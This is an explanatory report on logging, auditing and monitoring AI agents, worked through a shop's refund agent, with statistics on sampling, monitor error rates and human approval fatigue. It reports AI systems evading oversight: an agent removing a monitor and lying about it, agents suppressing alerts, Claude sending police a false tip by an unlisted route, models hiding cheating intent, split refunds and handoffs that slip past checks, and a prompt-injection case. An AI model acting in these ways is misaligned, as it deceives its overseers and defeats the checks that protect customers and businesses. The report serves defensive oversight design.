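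An employee who had colluded with a customer might later edit the log to turn a £350 refund into one of £150. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same fingerprint. Each entry carries the fingerprint of the one before. If H is the hash function and eᵢ the content of entry i, the entry's fingerprint is

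hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here is a chain of three entries. Real fingerprints are much longer, and these are invented.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £180, no approval needed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | £350, no approval | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | £40, no approval needed | b904 | 2fd8 |

If the employee changes £350 to £150, an auditor who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 gets, say, e63a instead of b904. The employee can replace the stored fingerprint with e63a, but entry 3 still contains b904. Correcting entry 3 changes its fingerprint too, so the employee has to recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

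With full control of the log, the employee can do that, and the chain will still be consistent. So the shop has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere the employee cannot reach, for instance by emailing it to its accountant every evening. If the accountant holds 2fd8 and the chain now ends in something else, one of the first three entries has changed. This copy also reveals whether anyone has deleted entries from the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The check would miss edits made before the evening's email.

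Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* also recommends signing every entry with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold, so that the agent cannot forge entries. The article, whose author is developing a product of this kind, acknowledges that Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs, but says that a log someone could silently alter has no evidentiary value. That is too strong, because English civil courts routinely accept ordinary business records and decide how much weight to give them. A hash chain is still useful when the log's owner is also the defendant, because it removes one ground for challenging the log.

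A chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the agent issues store credit through a loyalty-card tool that does not write to the log, every fingerprint will still match. The auditor can find such gaps only by comparing the log with records kept elsewhere. If the bank's records show 1,412 refunds for the week and the log shows 1,409, three refunds were not logged. Store credit can be checked against the loyalty scheme's accounts, but for leaked data there may be no other record to check. A chain also cannot show whether an entry was false when it was logged.

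### Random checks

Some audits can cover every entry. A simple database query will list, in seconds, all payments above £200 that have no matching approval. People have to find the breaches that a query cannot detect, such as a refund for a chair that came back with a different fault from the one the customer described. Suppose all five of the refund agent's weekly breaches are of this kind, and staff check 500 of the 50,000 actions, chosen at random.

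Let p be the breach rate and n the number of checks. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001 and n = 500, a weekly audit has about a 5% chance of finding anything, so it will find nothing in about 19 weeks out of 20. At the earlier estimate of £2 per check, the cumulative figures are as follows.

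| Checks | Time at 500 a week | Chance of seeing a breach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 week | 5% | £1,000 |
| 6,500 | 13 weeks | 48% | £13,000 |
| 26,000 | 1 year | 93% | £52,000 |
| 30,000 | 60 weeks | 95% | £60,000 |

Finding no breaches in a week's 500 checks is good evidence against a rate of 300 breaches a week, but almost no evidence against a rate of five. If the agent committed 50 a week, ten times the assumed number, the checks would still miss all of them about 61% of the time. The chance of finding at least one reaches 95% only at around 300 a week.

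Random checks also cost far more than they recover. At this rate, it takes an average of 10,000 checks, costing £20,000, to find one £400 breach. But they are useful for estimating the breach rate, which the Hand formula requires.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every breach. If reviewers miss one in five, the weekly chance falls to about 4%. The formula also assumes that the actions are chosen at random. Breaches often cluster after an update or around one persistent customer, so staff who read one busy morning's work from start to finish may see all five breaches or, more probably, none. Choosing the actions after the week ends also prevents the agent's instructions from revealing which ones staff will check.

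To catch refunds that the agent has split into two payments, the reviewer should draw whole orders at random and read everything the agent did on each. A 1% sample of single payments would contain both halves of only one in 10,000 split refunds.

Washington's safety inspectors, as described earlier, expect inspections to increase with the volume of work. Estimating the breach rate does not in itself require this. If the refund agent's volume doubled to 100,000 actions a week at the same breach rate, 500 checks would estimate the rate just as precisely. But the number of undetected breaches would double, and so would the loss, which justifies more checks to get a more precise estimate.

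### Risk-based checks

The shop can find far more breaches by checking the actions most likely to contain them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues for this approach across a company's agents, with heavier monitoring for one that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. The same reasoning applies to a single agent's actions. Suppose the shop singles out refunds just under £200, second refunds on one order and uses of an override, and these 500 actions a week contain four of the five breaches. Checking 400 of them each week would cost £800 and find about three breaches. Random checks would need more than a year to find that many.

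Checking only the chosen group cannot reveal a breach outside it, and evasion by definition takes routes the rule did not name. The shop should use its remaining 100 checks on a random sample of all other actions. This sample offers limited protection, because it has a 95% chance of revealing a new kind of breach in a given week only if the breach affects about 3% of those actions, or some 1,500 a week. Over 13 weeks, it has the same chance of revealing a breach that affects about 115 actions a week. When either method finds something new, the shop can add it to the risk group.

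### Storage cost and personal data

Srikumar and Nguyen also warn that logging everything is impractical. Their example is a bank that uses agents to take on new clients and records every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. For the shop, storage is cheap. If a basic entry takes two kilobytes, the shop's agent produces about five gigabytes of logs a year. Saving the full text that the model read and wrote at each step might take a hundred times as much space, but at 2p per gigabyte a month, that would still cost only about £10 a month by the end of the first year. The bank would pay much more for storage, but the main expense for either company is making logs searchable and having people read them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links that show which information led to which action as the most expensive item to record and query.

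Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers cut costs by recording, for example, one data packet in every thousand. This works for spotting unusual traffic, but it would rarely help settle a dispute about one refund, because the log would omit 999 of every 1,000 refunds. The shop should keep a basic entry for every action that pays, sends or changes something, and save space by recording less about look-ups and reasoning traces. It should also start by keeping more than it expects to need because, according to the international draft standard, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running.

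Personal data is a better reason than cost to keep less. Customers mention an operation, a divorce or a death when explaining a return, and the agent's conversations contain these details. UK and EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than they need it. Replacing the customer's name with an order number helps, but the law still applies because the shop can look up the order. The approval field also contains personal data, because it records what employees do.

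A sensible compromise is to keep the basic entry for the six years in which a customer might sue, conversations for some months, and reasoning traces for a few weeks unless a dispute arises. A few weeks may be too short for the recruitment agent once Article 26(6) applies, because the six-month minimum could cover traces that the system logs automatically.

Deleting data conflicts with the hash chain because removing a customer's message from an entry changes the entry's fingerprint, just as fraud would. One solution is to encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and calculate the fingerprint from the encrypted text. To erase the details, the shop destroys the key, which leaves the chain intact but makes that part of the entry unreadable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists encryption of selected fields among its privacy measures, along with limits on access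 and retention. It also lists differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any individual. Differential privacy suits a published monthly total, but it can't help prove what happened to one customer's £350.

### Records split between companies

The evidence about a single refund may be split among four companies. The shop has the order and the approval, the agent's developer has the tool calls, the model company has the model's input and output text, and the bank has the payment. Observer's article describes the likely result in a chain of medical agents, where each company's log shows that its own system worked but none records what passed between the systems.

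*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents, responsible for keeping such records coherent. The operator can attach a single task number to a request and require every system to log it. The operator also has to account for differences between the systems' clocks. In the example entry, the approval came 27 seconds before the payment. If the approval system's clock were a minute fast, the log would make it look as if staff had approved the refund only after the agent paid it.

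Srikumar and Nguyen want an industry-wide format that covers at least the model, tools and data involved in each step. Observer's article doubts that companies will agree on one soon, because a record that traces a hand-off also shows who is to blame. It predicts that the businesses that bear the liability will push for one, as insurers and buyers once pushed for maintenance records in aviation. A small company that cannot get a demand for such records into its contracts can still save everything it sends to the other companies and everything they send back, which covers both sides of each hand-off that passes through its own systems.

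## Detecting breaches and evasion

Audits usually find a wrongful refund days or weeks after the agent has paid it. An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks suspected breaches. If it works quickly enough, the shop can stop the payment. A careful shop would decide whether to buy a monitor based largely on how many breaches it catches and how many false alerts it raises.

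### What a monitor can watch

The earliest warning is often a refused request. If the payment system rejects a £350 refund, the shop learns what its agent attempted before any money has moved. One refusal means little, because the agent may have been passing on a customer's request. The agent's next action is more informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that often kept trying when it met a barrier, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. A refusal followed within minutes by a successful refund on the same order therefore warrants an alert. Monitoring refusals won't detect actions that need no permission, such as issuing store credit through an unrestricted tool.

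Completed actions show what the agent did, such as paying £350 with no matching approval. A monitor that checks them one at a time will miss a refund that looks normal but was issued for a false reason. It also detects harm only after it has happened, unless the payment system holds each refund until the monitor has scored it. Holding refunds is practical because customers already expect to wait a few days for their money, but delaying actions would be much harder for an agent that trades shares.

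Checking for patterns across many actions can expose a split refund. Two payments of £175 on one order both pass a single-action check, but a monitor that adds up refunds by order would flag the second and could hold it, although the first has already gone out. OpenAI built this kind of monitor for its long-running model. It follows the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. The shop's alerts must go to staff instead, because the refund agent's user is the customer. Pattern checks miss anything spread across accounts or systems that the monitor can't link.

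A reasoning trace may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models often stated plainly in their traces that they meant to cheat on a coding task, which a second model could flag. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts in training, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI now leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a sample triggers a monitor, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

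A trace can also mislead the monitor that reads it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), an article on a Spanish-language technology news site, cites METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, on an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. A monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the trace and about 50% when it could not, probably because the trace justified the actions persuasively. METR's staff had a similar problem when they used an OpenAI model to analyse other agents' transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote their warning that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent". The shop could score each refund twice, with and without the trace, and send it to staff when the scores disagree. But it may never get the full trace, because some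 developers give customers only a summary.

Real-world outcomes are the hardest evidence to falsify, but they almost always appear after the harm is done. A stock count may show that a chair never came back, or a seller may notice missing earnings. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using AI models to read users' reactions for signs of failure, including failures nobody had thought to look for. In the shop, this would help find customers whose justified claims the agent had refused. It would seldom find overpayments, because customers are happy to receive them.

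### How evasion happens

An agent may reach a forbidden result by a route the rule does not name. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent Philadelphia police a tip written as if from someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, though the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam. A monitor that checked only for the listed prohibitions would not have flagged the submission.

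An agent may also split a task into parts that each look harmless, as with the two payments of £175. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that a monitor has to consider where a sequence of actions is leading, as well as whether each action is allowed.

A restricted agent can breach its limits by passing work to another agent. If the refund agent asks a loyalty agent to issue £350 in store credit, each agent's record shows an ordinary request, and only a monitor that follows the task across both will detect the breach. When METR's David Rein tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, he found that a bug had left work passed to subordinate agents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, according to Diario TI.

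Finally, the agent may give an incomplete or false report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used simulated customer-service tasks to compare ways of detecting agents that claim success after failing. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, a simple statistical classifier caught 72% of the false claims, while the strongest AI judge caught 13%. The classifier was also more than 3,000 times faster. So a large model isn't necessarily the best monitor for the shop. But a classifier of this type needs labelled examples to learn from, which a new deployer won't have. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and the paper recommends it only for choosing which runs people should review.

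### Misunderstanding, manipulation and concealment

If an agent is limited to refunding £200 per order but refunds £350, the breach can have very different causes. The agent may have thought the limit applied to each item. A customer may have sent it a message disguised as an instruction from head office. Or the agent may have known that the rule forbade the payment, made it anyway and left it out of its report.

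Misunderstanding seems to be the most common cause of breaches. A Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents, and the company reports that most of the flagged events reflected misunderstanding or excessive zeal. Outside manipulation is also well documented. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a case in which text hidden in a webpage directed Comet, Perplexity's web-browsing agent, to a user's bank to extract login details.

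Deliberate concealment is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. In tests designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, special training cut the o3 model's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

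Real incidents are often difficult to classify. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during two coding tasks. One agent, running GPT-6 Astra, removed monitoring from a user's code and falsely denied it when the user asked, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The other suppressed security alerts based on an earlier instruction about messages, which could be an honest misreading or an excuse. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to Ghaffary's (2026) *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. A shop using an agent has little chance of classifying such incidents if the company that trained the models can't.

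A duty to detect breaches need not depend on whether the agent intended them. A seller loses the same money either way, and the shop can't limit detection to deliberate evasion because it can investigate the cause only after finding the breach. Three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) took this approach in voluntary guidance of October 2026. Their definition of a control incident covers "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies or controls, and it doesn't mention motive. The guidance concerns the training and evaluation of the most advanced systems, so it applies to the shop only by analogy, and one £350 refund might not count as significant.

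The right fix depends on the cause of the breach. Clearer wording may resolve a misunderstanding, while manipulation calls for limits on what a customer's message can trigger. If the agent concealed its actions, the shop has to stop relying on the agent's reports and give less weight to its traces.

### How many alerts are real

A monitor can make two kinds of error. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of real misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate as the share of harmless behaviour that it flags by mistake. Suppose the shop's monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. In a week with 50,000 actions, five of them breaches, it would on average catch four breaches, miss one, and raise about 250 false alarms.

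| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Permitted actions | about 250 | about 49,745 | 49,995 |

Only 4 of the 254 alerts (1.6%) are real. The monitor wrongly flags one permitted action in 200, but permitted actions outnumber breaches by almost 10,000 to one, so even this low error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

It costs £2 for a person to check each alert, so 254 alerts cost £508. Running the software costs another £300 a week, which brings the total to £808. The four breaches would have cost £1,600, so the monitor saves the shop £792 a week if it holds the payments and staff recognise all four breaches. The earlier negligence calculation used this screening cost, rounded to £800.

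The monitor is no longer worth buying once the false alarm rate passes about 1.3%, because checking the alerts and running the software then cost more than £1,600.

Published tests suggest that a detection rate of 80% with a false alarm rate of 0.5% is demanding but not absurd. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI judge caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. About 8% of the test cases were rogue, a share the paper calls realistic, so 60% of the alerts were real. At the shop, only 0.01% of actions are rogue. If the same error rates applied to each action, the shop would receive about 2,800 false alerts a week and fewer than five real ones, and checking them would cost about £5,600.

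Hall and Thompson tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, as auditors of transcripts that people had labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all cheating on benchmark tasks and around 80% of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. They consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case.

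A monitor catches fewer breaches when the shop allows fewer false alarms or when the breach is of an unfamiliar kind. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on failures outside their training examples. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a monitor built on a small Google model caught 33.7% of these failures. This rose to only 36.0% when the monitor was combined with a measure of how unusual the text was. A monitor that performed like this would save the shop about £670 a week but cost about £800. Larger models probably do better, but a shop that relies on a vendor's figure should find out which failures the vendor tested.

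The shop can reduce false alerts with a second check. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first flagged. Suppose a second AI reviewer reads the shop's 254 weekly alerts, dismisses 80% of the false ones and wrongly dismisses a tenth of the real ones. Staff then check about 54 alerts a week. The shop stops an average of 3.6 breaches a week instead of four, but the staff time saved is worth more than the loss from the missed breaches, so the second reviewer is worth buying if it costs less than about £240 a week.

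### How OpenAI monitors its coding agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) is the fullest recent account of a monitor in real use. It covers training, evaluation and Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI's staff use. Most activity first passes through probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal computations for worrying patterns. OpenAI sends everything the probes flag to the next stage, along with a random 5% of the rest to catch what they miss.

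Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to an AI reviewer. The reviewer examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use whenever the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. A further stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence, so that the system doesn't depend on the agent's own account of events.

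According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the monitoring system now covers all internal Codex traffic. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version in July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found. Gaps like this reduce the real catch rate. If breaches are spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that covers 90% of it and catches 80% of the breaches there catches 72% of all breaches.

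Where OpenAI has enabled urgent notifications, the most serious alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident and found that the current system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before Hugging Face's systems were breached.

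None of those times applies to the coding agents. Because of false alarms, OpenAI cannot keep notifications on around the clock for all its systems. Only the training of its most advanced models can trigger notifications at night, and notifications for internal Codex traffic are off. The company has published no detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders can judge the coverage of its Codex monitoring but not its accuracy or how soon a person would respond. It reports only that monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on two sibling models, and acknowledges that this was partly because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol.

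OpenAI also monitors some outside use of its most capable models. When it does, the system can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's own security team, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. A shop that bought such a model would therefore have to read the alerts itself.

Anthropic relies more on reviewing transcripts afterwards. Its August 2026 risk report says that it checks some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of transcripts, and that traffic included incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. METR's October review found that human review ran days behind. Anthropic found the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

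### Measuring missed breaches

If the shop's monitor raises no alerts for a week, it is almost certainly broken or switched off, because it normally raises about 250 false ones. A week in which staff check 250 alerts and confirm no breach is harder to interpret. If each breach is caught or missed independently, the chance of missing all five is about 0.03% with a catch rate of 80%, and about 13% with the 33.7% rate for unfamiliar failures. If all five went through a tool that the monitor doesn't cover, it would miss them all.

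To find out how much a monitor misses, the shop can plant breaches of its own. Suppose it writes records of 100 refunds that break the rule and feeds them to the monitor with payments disabled. The monitor flags 80, so the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. If staff confirm 52 real breaches over 13 weeks, the estimated total is

52 ÷ 0.8 = 65

so about 13 escaped. Some planted cases should go through to the staff who check alerts, without warning, because a breach that they dismiss escapes too.

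The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted breaches resemble the real ones. Suppose 50 of the test cases were single payments above £200, of which the monitor flagged 48, and 50 were split refunds, of which it flagged 32. If a barrier already blocks large single payments, nearly all the real breaches will be split refunds. The catch rate to use is then 64%, so the 52 confirmed breaches imply a total of about 81, with 29 missed. The shop should therefore keep a separate score for each kind of breach, and add a new kind whenever an audit or a complaint reveals one. The audit still needs its random sample, because planted cases can't reveal a route that nobody has thought of.

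OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It also recreated a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and ran the model in them again under the new monitor. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But a live model may behave differently on a second run, or detect that it is being tested. Feeding the monitor a fixed record avoids both problems, but tests only the monitor.

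Very rare breaches are also hard to measure. OpenAI has a method for estimating, before release, how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, but it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop's wrongful refunds, at one in 10,000 actions, are common enough to measure in a test of that size. A leak of customers' bank details once in ten years would be one in 26 million actions. The shop can't run a test large enough to establish that rate, but it can plant a fake leak today and check whether anyone gets an alert.

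## How machine monitoring differs from human supervision

The refund agent takes 50,000 actions a week, or one every 12 seconds, day and night. If a person needs four minutes to check an action and one minute to record the decision, checking them all takes about 4,167 hours a week, or full-time work for about 104 people. The automated monitor scores the same actions for £300. People cannot match its speed or coverage, so the case for human supervision depends on how well they judge the few actions they see.

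*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than their supervisors can follow. Every additional agent makes it worse, and it can begin long before anything visibly fails. Supervisors keep approving actions but stop forming their own views, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the agents' work.

### Approval, live supervision and later review

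Requiring approval before an action lets a person prevent a breach, but it delays the work, so it suits actions that are rare and costly. If 50 refunds a week exceed £200 and each takes five minutes to review, staff spend about four hours a week on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends pausing only the steps that depend on the decision, so the agent can serve other customers in the meantime. Staff may also want to change an action instead of only accepting or refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon service, Bedrock Agents, that can hand control to a person who changes the details before the action goes ahead. An employee could then cut a £350 refund to £175 because the customer kept half the order.

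*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents, by design, look for another route when someone denies them permission. If staff refuse the £350 refund, the agent may offer £350 in store credit instead, so the refusal should cover every tool that can compensate that customer.

In live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. This is practical with a coding agent that spends an hour on a task. People seem to move towards live supervision as they gain experience. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Nobody can interrupt a refund that takes less than a second, but a supervisor who notices 20 refunds to new accounts in ten minutes can pause the agent before it issues another.

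Later review can be the most careful form of human supervision because no customer is waiting for the answer, but it comes too late for an action the shop cannot undo. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it is not enough by itself for irreversible actions that would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A discriminatory rejection by the recruitment agent might meet that description, but a £150 overpayment would not.

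The same paper reports a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The refund agent combines all three, because it reads strangers' messages, sees payment details and moves money. The Spanish guidance does not bind a British shop, but a stranger's message could still cause the shop's agent to misuse its access and harm other customers.

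### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to use a button or similar control to stop the system in a safe state. An agent that halts after paying a refund but before recording it is not in a safe state, because it may pay again when it restarts. These duties will cover the shop's recruitment agent from December 2027, but not its refund agent.

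Gardhouse and colleagues object that the article naively assumes people can follow an agent in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified which events should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something nobody specified. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed because there is no earlier state to return to.

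If the recruitment agent emails one rejection a second, it will finish all 2,000 applicants in 33 minutes, and a recruiter who was at lunch will return too late to stop it. If the shop holds the emails until the next morning, the recruiter has time to use the stop button. The objection is therefore right about agents that act as soon as they decide, but the deployer can often choose to slow them down. A night's delay does little harm in recruitment, though it would defeat the purpose of an agent that trades shares or fends off hackers.

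The article is also less demanding than the objection suggests, because it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads this to mean that the form of oversight depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. The article requires a human check before action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For the recruitment agent, a recruiter who understands its overall results and can freeze the outgoing emails may well be enough.

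Article 14 also requires the developer to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce. For example, an inspector can check that a recruiter took a course on automation bias, but not whether the recruiter remains aware of it while reviewing applications.

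### Approval by habit

Controlled studies suggest that the bias is strong even in experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures do not carry over to a hospital with a real system.

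Effort also affects human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the shop's staff can approve a refund with one click but must write a reason to refuse it, they may approve refunds they should refuse.

The best evidence about agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented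 for approval. They evidently read the plans they rejected, though they may have disliked the design rather than spotted a danger.

Anthropic then ran an experiment in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a product to promote, and testers in a disposable environment had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Even so, the result suggests that a person's approval is poor evidence that they checked the request.

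*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) attributes such failures to fatigue. It compares a reviewer who receives five requests a day and reads each one with a reviewer who receives 500 and approves the malicious one among them. The decline from 17% to 5% supports this explanation. But people missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so sending them fewer requests will not be enough.

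Part of the problem is that approval requests can leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 of these reports the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code hidden in the script. The shop's approval screen should show more than an amount and an order number. It could add "This customer received £150 this morning, and the warehouse has no record of the return" so that the employee has information on which to base a decision.

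Habit also seems to build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Reviewers also left about a fifth fewer comments on the agents' code, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habit. They acknowledge that the code may have improved. Better code would also need fewer comments, so the drop in comments does not show which explanation is right.

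Staff at the shop could easily fall into the same habit, because fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. If they dismiss half of the real ones, the monitor prevents losses of only £800 a week, slightly less than it costs. Attackers can also deliberately wear reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries, which Google DeepMind anticipates in work cited by the Singapore Consensus.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several remedies. If a reviewer misses test cases that the deployer planted, the deployer can give the reviewer a break, other work or new training. It can also keep people from reviewing decisions they benefit from, so that a manager who earns a bonus for fast refunds does not approve them. For the recruitment agent, the shop could have a recruiter rank a few applicants each week before seeing the agent's ranking. This takes longer than confirming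 the agent's list, but it keeps the agent from influencing the recruiter's judgment.

### A classifier instead of permission requests

Anthropic now offers a classifier, a type of automated monitor, in place of most requests for the user's approval. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without a check. Most other actions first go through a fast check that leans towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons about any action the first one flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

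In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. These rates are close to the 0.5% and 20% assumed for the shop's monitor. Because there were only 52 cases, however, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, and it depends heavily on the work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) found that the classifier setup missed 81% of dangerous actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks.

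Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands that it had shown to the 1,053 testers. Its published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands, and its rate did not fall in long sessions. Weaker evidence from ordinary use also favors the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

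According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start with the classifier on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people examine each change carefully, because one more permission request would probably catch very little.

### Context and shared blind spots

A machine monitor applies the same standard at all hours, but it also repeats the same mistakes, so a fraudster who finds one gap can exploit it repeatedly. Two employees would probably not both keep falling for the same story for long.

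People's greatest advantage should be in understanding context. When Anthropic examined the classifier's misses, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that treats approval of one £350 refund as permission for the next. An employee can ask the colleague who gave the approval, or may know that the supplier recalled those chairs last week. This advantage disappears if the employee has only 20 seconds to decide and sees only the details the agent selected.

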